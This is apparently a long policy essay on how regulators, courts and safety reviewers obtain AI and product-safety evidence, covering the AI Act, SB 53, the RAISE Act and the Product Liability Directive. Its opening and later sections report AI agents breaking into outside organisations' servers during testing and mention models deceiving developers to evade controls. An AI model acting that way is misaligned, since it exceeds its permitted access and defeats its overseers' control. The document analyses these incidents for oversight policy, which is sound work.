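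The Commission then turned to the summer's two containment failures. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

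In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and said it had "only sent requests for information". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), so it is too early to tell how well the powers work. The Commission has obtained answers that it couldn't get through voluntary requests, but outsiders don't know how good those answers are.

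The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on them. Stanciuc reports the opposing view that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The dispute matters because a company need not answer questions about anything outside the law's scope.

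### California and New York

American states have relied more on requiring developers to publish information than on demanding it from them. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it much closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

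Under either law, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators took part. Californian officials also receive regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally and that the public may never hear of.

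| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials can demand | Documents, information and access to the model | Subpoenas from the attorney general in an investigation | Subpoenas from the attorney general in an investigation |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
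| Protection for insiders | EU whistleblower directive | Specific protection for safety staff | General employment law |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither state has an equivalent of Article 92, so officials can't routinely test a model. A subpoena can obtain documents, but the attorney general needs a reason to start investigating. The penalties are also small for large companies, since one with a turnover of €40 billion takes in $1 million in roughly a quarter of an hour.

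California's rule on redactions is better than the one that governed METR's November assessment. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets and security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. Clara would at least know that a test log existed, and an investigator could later read it.

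### Facts that nobody outside suspects

Every demand for information has to describe what it seeks. Article 91 requires the Commission to specify the information it wants, and Licence Condition 14 covers the documents that the nuclear regulator specifies. A legal power solves the first of Clara's problems, since the manufacturer can no longer simply refuse to hand over the test log, but it does much less to uncover facts she has never thought of.

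An inspector who doesn't know what went wrong can partly overcome this by requesting a type of record instead of a specific fact. She can demand "the log of every test since January, including discarded runs" without suspecting a power failure. Good inspectors write broad requests for this reason. The Commission's question about how many incidents there had been was also broad, though the companies had already disclosed the incidents that prompted it.

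In the EU, the Commission can request only information necessary for assessing compliance, not everything a company has. A very broad request produces thousands of pages, and a reviewer like Ben could read them all without noticing what mattered. Requests for documents can't reveal facts that nobody wrote down, such as the technician's story about the battery.

| Power | What the reviewer has to know first | The five power failures | The battery problem |
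|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | What type of record to ask for | In the test log | Not in any document |
| Inspect or test | What to try, or whom to talk to | Found by cutting the power | Found only by luck, or by talking to the technician |
| Refuse permission | What a complete case contains | Found if she insists on the log | Missed, because the case looks complete |
| Hear from insiders | Nothing | Found if an engineer speaks up | Found if the technician speaks up |

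### Standing duties to report

A legislature can also require companies to report certain facts without being asked. Nuclear operators in Britain must have arrangements for reporting incidents on their sites, and the EU and both American states require AI companies to report serious incidents. The reviewer still has to describe what she wants, but she does it once, in advance and in general terms.

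SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might meet neither description.

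In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a wider duty that would include near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't. They noted that existing databases of AI incidents mostly record harm that has already occurred. Suppose one containment failure in 30 injures somebody. Under a law that covers only injuries, the regulator would get its first report after an average of 29 unreported failures, each of which it could have investigated to find out how the agent got out.

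Kolt and colleagues also propose that developers report on current and upcoming training runs, the results of internal and external safety tests, and cases where their own risk procedures failed. Governments would receive all of this. Other developers and independent experts would receive the information on risks and safeguards, but not the commercially sensitive details of how a company trains its models. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, which gives them some reason to take part.

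Even a broad reporting duty depends on someone in the company recognising that a fact is reportable. The technician restarted the shutdown system and thought no more about it. He would have said nothing if his employer had to report "any failure in use", because the system was in the workshop, but he might have reported the stop if the duty covered "any unexpected stop, wherever it happens".

None of the three AI laws requires a company to register a safety test before running it, although a register would let the regulator notice when a result is missing.

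### Protecting people who speak up

Insiders can reveal facts that reviewers didn't know to ask about. California law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, or use confidentiality agreements to stop them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their response.

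The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, but not conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR. Whatever the truth about the dismissals at OpenAI, a safety researcher in the same position who wanted this protection would have to take her concerns to a manager or a government office, even if an outside evaluator worked beside her and would understand them at once. The technician might not have qualified for the protection, because his job was to repair equipment, not to manage risk. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees but mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

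New York's RAISE Act does not specifically protect workers who raise concerns. The state's general employment law protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That may cover a report of a clear danger, but it is much less likely to cover a doubt about whether forty hours of testing was enough.

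In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Under the directive, an employer that dismisses someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California. European law may give them a place to report but little protection from an American employer.

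Under any of these laws, an employee who loses her job may win compensation only years later, so the prospect of compensation gives her little reason to risk her job now. Protected disclosures are therefore a useful supplement to the other powers, but a regulator shouldn't rely on them to discover any particular fact.

### Secrets, security and cost

Companies object that a regulator with these powers will learn their trade secrets. This objection is much weaker here than it was against publishing METR's evidence, because officials don't compete with the companies. Article 78 of the AI Act also allows officials to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to protect it and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission could read the details that Anthropic redacted without any rival seeing them.

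Because of this confidentiality, the public still has to trust the regulator's conclusion, as Clara has to trust Elena's. But unlike Elena, the Commission can't lose its access by annoying the manufacturer.

The security objection is stronger. A government office that held copies of several companies' model weights would be an obvious target for spies, and one successful attack could expose them all. The Commission could avoid most of this risk by examining the weights on the company's own machines, which its rules allow. Its power to switch off logging makes that harder to accept, because without logs the company couldn't detect a thief using an official's stolen password. A reasonable compromise would be for a third party to keep the logs and open them only if someone suspected a breach.

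Limited resources constrain the regulator more than the companies. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 30 companies each sent a 200-page report every quarter, each member of the unit would have to read about 670 pages a year, which is easy. Checking whether the reports are true is harder, because repeating one company's tests could occupy several people for weeks. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

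A legal power can also make companies less candid. Anthropic volunteered a correction to METR that weakened Anthropic's own case. But a company that faces a fine of 3% of its turnover for a wrong answer may leave the reply to its lawyers, who will admit as little as they can. It may avoid running a test whose result it would have to disclose, although the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to evaluate them anyway. A regulator could preserve some candour by promising not to fine a company that corrects an honest mistake before anyone else finds it.

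## Disclosure orders and presumptions in court

Someone injured by a product usually knows less about it than a regulator does. She has never seen the test log, has no right to inspect the factory, and may not know which part failed. But she can sue, and courts have long been able to order the party holding the evidence to disclose it, and to decide the facts against that party if it doesn't.

### Orders, inferences and presumptions

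A disclosure order is a court's order that a party produce evidence it holds. If a court orders the manufacturer of the shutdown system to produce its test log, the manufacturer can no longer withhold it simply by saying it is confidential. If the manufacturer still doesn't produce the log, the court can fine it. But the manufacturer may lose less by paying a fine than by producing the log, so courts also draw conclusions about what the missing evidence would have shown.

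An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing or destroyed evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and kept them. Nobody could value the stones because only the goldsmith could produce them. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise.

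A rebuttable presumption is a fact the court takes as established unless the other party disproves it. It is easy to confuse with an adverse inference because both can count against a party that withholds evidence.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 45% chance that a shutdown system was defective, and then learns that a page of its test log is missing. If pages go missing three times as often when they record a failure, the judge should raise the estimate to about 71%. If a flood destroyed the whole archive, the missing page is not evidence of a defect, and the estimate should stay at 45%. An adverse inference therefore depends on why the evidence is missing, and the judge may decline to draw one.

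Once the conditions of a presumption hold, the judge must treat the system as defective until the manufacturer proves that it wasn't. The judge doesn't estimate anything, so a presumption can decide a case even when the judge has no idea what the evidence would have shown. The ruling about the jewel was closer to a presumption, since the jury had to assume the stones were of the best quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

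### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. The directive excludes nuclear accidents that international conventions cover.

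Proving a defect is hard when the product is complex. The law firm CMS notes that many respondents to the public consultation on the directive saw the burden of proof as an obstacle. Articles 9 and 10 keep the burden on the claimant but lighten it.

Under Article 9, the claimant must first present facts and evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The directive doesn't state how precisely the claimant must identify the documents, which matters a great deal to someone who has never seen the manufacturer's files.

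The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and weigh everyone's legitimate interests, including in protecting trade secrets. If the defendant has to disclose a trade secret, the court can take measures to keep it confidential during and after the case. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, if this wouldn't cost too much. That would help a claimant with Ben's problem, since a complete log is of little use to someone who can't read it. A defendant can obtain evidence from the claimant in a similar way.

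Article 10 then lists the presumptions:

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
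| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, but the one about safety rules may conflict with another part of the law. Gerhard Wagner, a legal scholar at Humboldt University who advised the German parliament on its version of the law, explains in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that breaking a safety rule makes a product defective under Article 7 but only creates a presumption of defectiveness under Article 10. A company can argue that its product was safe anyway only if the Article 10 reading is correct. Wagner expects the EU's Court of Justice to decide.

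The presumption for excessive difficulty may matter most for AI. A developer could obey an Article 9 order in full and hand over a model's weights, training data and test results, and the claimant might still be unable to say why the model did what it did. The developer might not know either, in which case disclosure could not give the claimant an explanation.

A company can still escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer succeeded with this defence under the German version of the old rules. The defence may be more useful to developers of new AI systems, because researchers often discover what a model can do long after its release.

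### Which countries are ready

The directive binds governments, which must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Until they do, an injured person generally can't rely on it directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

Several countries will miss the deadline. With less than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the only countries that had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

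Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on a draft in November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

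Countries can make the rules stricter or looser only where the directive allows it, but differences are appearing anyway. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts used less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties", so claimants there might obtain that presumption more easily.

### An injury at the plant

Fatima works at a chemical plant, which installs a new shutdown system in January 2027. One night the power fails, a valve that should have closed stays open, and escaping steam burns her. The system's software records every command it sends, but only the manufacturer can read the log. The manufacturer blames the valve, which it didn't make and which the plant had to maintain.

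Under ordinary rules of proof, Fatima can easily prove her burns, but not what caused them. Her expert examines what is left and thinks there is a 45% chance that the software failed, a 35% chance that the valve was stuck, and a 20% chance that somebody had switched the system off. An English judge would need to find that the software was more likely than not to blame, and a German judge would need to be convinced of it, which is a considerably higher standard. She would lose in either court. If 100 people sued with the same evidence, all of them would lose, although the software would have injured about 45 of them.

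Under the directive, she doesn't yet have to prove anything about the software. She presents the grid operator's record of the power cut, photographs of the open valve and her expert's report, which should make her claim plausible. She asks for the log, the records of the power-failure tests and the software's source code. The court orders disclosure of the log and the test records but not the source code, because the log should show whether the system sent the command.

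If the log shows that the controller restarted and never sent the command, Fatima can prove the defect directly. Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and a shutdown system is such a product. If the log shows that the controller sent the command and the valve did not respond, she rightly loses her claim against the manufacturer, but she may still have a claim against whoever maintained the valve.

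If the manufacturer refuses to produce the log, the court presumes that the system was defective. The manufacturer can still rebut this, for example with an engineer's report that the valve had rusted open weeks earlier. Fatima also needs to show that the defect caused her burns. The court presumes this when it has "been established" that the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. The directive leaves unclear whether a presumed defect counts as an established one, and how a court can tell what damage is typical of a defect that nobody has identified. Courts will have to settle both questions, and a narrow reading would make the penalty for refusing much weaker.

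The manufacturer might instead produce a log that the power cut had partly corrupted. Suppose Fatima's expert thinks there is a 65% chance that the software failed. That would be enough for an English judge under ordinary rules but probably not for a German one. The presumption for excessive difficulty could help her in the German court, because she only has to show that a defect is likely. It therefore helps claimants most in countries where courts usually demand more than a bare probability.

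The directive deals much better with evidence that a company withholds than with evidence that no longer exists. Fatima's case would be hardest if the software overwrote its log every 30 days and nobody had saved a copy. The manufacturer would no longer have the log at its disposal, so it wouldn't obviously have failed to disclose it. She would have to rely on national rules about lost evidence, or on the presumption for excessive difficulty with only a 45% chance in her favour.

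### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, which would have covered claims that somebody was at fault for harm caused by AI. People need such claims when product liability doesn't cover the harm. For example, Wagner argues that product liability doesn't apply if a patient is harmed by a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice, because the law doesn't treat information as a product.

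The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine and recruitment. A claimant would have had to show that her claim was plausible and that she had made reasonable attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. Someone whose request for evidence a company had refused could have gone to court before suing. Courts could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence, which might have saved Fatima's log if the system had counted as high-risk.

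If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the duty of care that the evidence concerned. A second presumption concerned causation. Suppose a developer skipped a required check of its training data and its system later missed a patient's tumour. The patient would have had to show that the developer was at fault, that the missed tumour led to harm, and that the skipped check was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output. The court would then have presumed that the skipped check did influence the output. The defendant could have rebutted both presumptions.

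In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The argument revived after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm, including harm they cause while developing and testing models, as the maker of an exploding phone charger would be. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts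 of which were not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had made a similar point in Dublin that month.

The AI Act only partly meets the demand for liability rules. The Commission can fine a developer under the Act, but a fine doesn't compensate the person who was harmed, and she can't use the Commission's confidential files to prove her case. Wagner's argument for dropping the proposal is better, though it concerns a narrower group of harms. Many harms outside product liability involve reputation, privacy and free speech, which he thinks ordinary national tort law is better suited to balancing.

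Supporters may also expect too much from the 2022 proposal. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose coding agent that escapes from a test isn't obviously one of them. Even under the proposal, Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents entered, would have had to show that OpenAI was at fault. Without it, Hugging Face has less help, because a company can't claim under the Product Liability Directive. A law that covered development and testing, as van Sparrentak wants, would have to be broader than the proposal the Commission withdrew.

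### American discovery

American courts give claimants much more access. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, once a lawsuit survives the initial objections, a party can demand any unprivileged information that is relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs. In this process, called discovery, the parties request documents from each other, usually without a judge's order, and their lawyers can question witnesses under oath before the trial.

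If Fatima's lawyer asked the manufacturer's technician whether he had ever seen the system freeze, he might mention the backup battery. Article 9 of the directive gives her access to evidence the manufacturer holds, but it gives her no right to question its staff before trial, so any such right would depend on national law.

An American judge can punish a party that disobeys a discovery order by treating the disputed facts as established, barring some of its evidence or deciding the whole case against it. Lost electronic records come under a separate rule, which has been more forgiving since 2015. If a company should have preserved the records, didn't take reasonable steps to do so and can't replace them, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. But the judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to the company, or let the jury do so, only if the company meant to deprive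 the other side of them.

The directive is stricter in that its presumption of a defect applies regardless of why the company failed to disclose, but more lenient in that it contains no general duty to preserve evidence.

Discovery still depends on the company's account of what evidence it has. In 2019, a Tesla using its Autopilot software hit a couple in Florida, killing one of them. The *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that Tesla told the people suing it that it didn't have key data from the crash. Their expert then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Tesla denied acting improperly. The claimants could check Tesla's account because they had the car, but someone harmed by a model that runs on the developer's servers has no such device to examine.

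### Counting a withheld test against a safety case

A reviewer of a safety case could borrow the presumption and treat a withheld test result as a bad one. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. A company has a test result that bears on its safety claim, and the reviewer can't get it elsewhere.
2. The reviewer has asked for the result and explained why it matters.
3. The company could show it to her in confidence but doesn't.
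4. Companies withhold bad results more often than good ones.
5. So a withheld result is more likely to be bad than an ordinary one.
6. If the reviewer wrongly presumes that the result is bad, the company can correct her by showing it. If she wrongly presumes that it is good, she may never find out.
7. So she should treat the result as bad until the company shows otherwise.

The first premise limits the rule to tests the reviewer knows about, so the rule would work much better alongside a register of planned tests.

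The fourth premise comes from the economic theory of silence and is plausible, but it supports only an adverse inference. A withheld result might have a 20% chance of being bad when an ordinary one has a 10% chance, but that doesn't justify treating it as certainly bad. The sixth premise, that the company can settle the question and the reviewer can't, justifies a presumption whether or not the result is probably bad.

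The rule would also make its assumption more accurate. Suppose 100 companies each withhold a result, and 30 of the results are bad. A reviewer who presumes that every withheld result is bad is wrong about 70 companies. But the rule gives those 70 a reason to show her their results. If 60 of them do and the 30 with bad results stay silent, only 40 companies are still withholding results, and the presumption is right about 30 of them.

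Its effect on a safety case could be large. In the earlier example, ten passes out of ten lowered the chance that a system was deficient from 20% to about 1%. If the company also withheld one result and the reviewer counted it as a failure, the chance would be about 7%. With two such results, it would be about 30%, higher than before any tests.

A reviewer can already reject a case because the company hasn't proved its claim, but the presumption helps a reviewer like David, who is afraid to refuse. If the regulator's published rule requires every reviewer to count a withheld result as a failure, he doesn't have to defend his refusal to the manufacturer as a personal judgement. The company also knows in advance that withholding a result will count against it. Evaluators such as METR, which can't refuse anybody a licence, could still apply the rule to their own conclusions and report that they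 had done so.

### Innocent reasons for silence

A company may withhold a result because disclosing it would help an attacker, reveal a trade secret or expose somebody's medical records. Counting such a result as a failure would penalise a sound system even though the company had a good reason to withhold the result.

Courts have the same problem and deal with it mainly by controlling who sees the evidence. In *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, argued that the German bill didn't control access well enough. At least one person from the opposing side would always see the secret, and the maximum fine for misusing it was €100,000, less than many secrets are worth. DIHK preferred the French approach, which lets a judge or expert examine a document without showing it to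 the claimant. Wagner also asked for such a closed procedure.

Confidentiality is easier to protect in a safety review than in a lawsuit, because the reviewer isn't the company's opponent and needn't show the result to anyone else. The presumption should therefore apply only when a company refuses to show a result even to a reviewer who has promised to keep it secret. Under that rule, redacting text from the public version would not count against Anthropic if METR had seen the full text.

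A company might still have an innocent reason for withholding a test result, such as a customer contract that forbids disclosure or a security agency's decision to classify it. But the reviewer still doesn't know whether the system passed, and the people near the plant bear the risk whatever the reason. The rule should make clear that it isn't an accusation. If a company can prove that the law forbids disclosure, it would be fairer to leave the result out and ask for a different test than to count it as a failure.

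### Speculative challenges

If every withheld result counts as a failure, a hostile challenger could demand a thousand results and wait for the company to miss some. DIHK raised this worry about lawsuits, warning of claimants who sue to look for evidence and competitors who secretly use a claimant to obtain trade secrets. It overstated the consequences of incomplete disclosure when it said the company would lose its case, because the company could rebut the presumption and the claimant would still have to prove her damage.

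The German government expected few such disputes. Its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundestag, 2026), put the yearly cost of the disclosure rules at about €26,000 for all companies combined and €35,000 for the courts. Those sums would pay for very few lawsuits about complex software, so the estimate may be far too low. Nobody can check it until courts have applied the new rules for a few years.

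The directive guards against speculative claims mainly by requiring them to be plausible, a requirement that doesn't transfer easily to safety review. Fatima's claim is plausible largely because steam burned her during a power cut. A reviewer usually works before any accident, so she has no injury to point to. If reviewers must first give evidence that something is wrong, the rule will fail exactly those who lack information.

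A regulator could solve this by publishing a list of the results that every safety case of a given type must include, such as all test runs under each kind of fault the plant has recorded. Omitting a listed result would count as a failure without further argument. For any other result, the challenger would have to name a specific defeater and explain how the result would confirm or remove it. A challenger who demanded a thousand results would have to write a thousand explanations, and the reviewer could dismiss the poor ones.

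### Fewer records

The most damaging objection is that companies may respond by running fewer tests and keeping fewer records, since they can't withhold a result or a log that doesn't exist. If a recorded failure delays approval by six months and a missing record leads only to an awkward question, a company that cares about speed will keep few records.

DIHK predicted the opposite for product liability. It thought companies would need complete records from development onwards, because a court might hold a failed test against them unless they could show what they had changed afterwards. Both predictions could be right about different companies. A company that expects to win needs records to rebut a presumption, while one that knows about a serious flaw may prefer to keep no records.

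The remedy is to make a missing record count against a company at least as much as a bad one. The directive already does this to some extent. According to its preamble, the presumption for breaking a safety rule also covers a product that lacks a logging function the law requires. The AI Act will require such logging for high-risk systems, although the EU has delayed those duties. A regulator of safety cases could list the records companies must keep and for how long, and treat a missing test result as the worst one the test could plausibly have produced. It could make an exception for accidental losses, such as in a fire, if the company repeats the test.

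The rule also has to be fair to companies that do keep records. Suppose one manufacturer runs 20 tests, finds two faults, fixes both and passes every repeat, while another runs five easy tests and passes them all. A reviewer who only counts failures will prefer the second, and the engineers at the first will learn to test less. The reviewer should count a failure against the system only if the company hasn't shown that it found the cause and fixed it.
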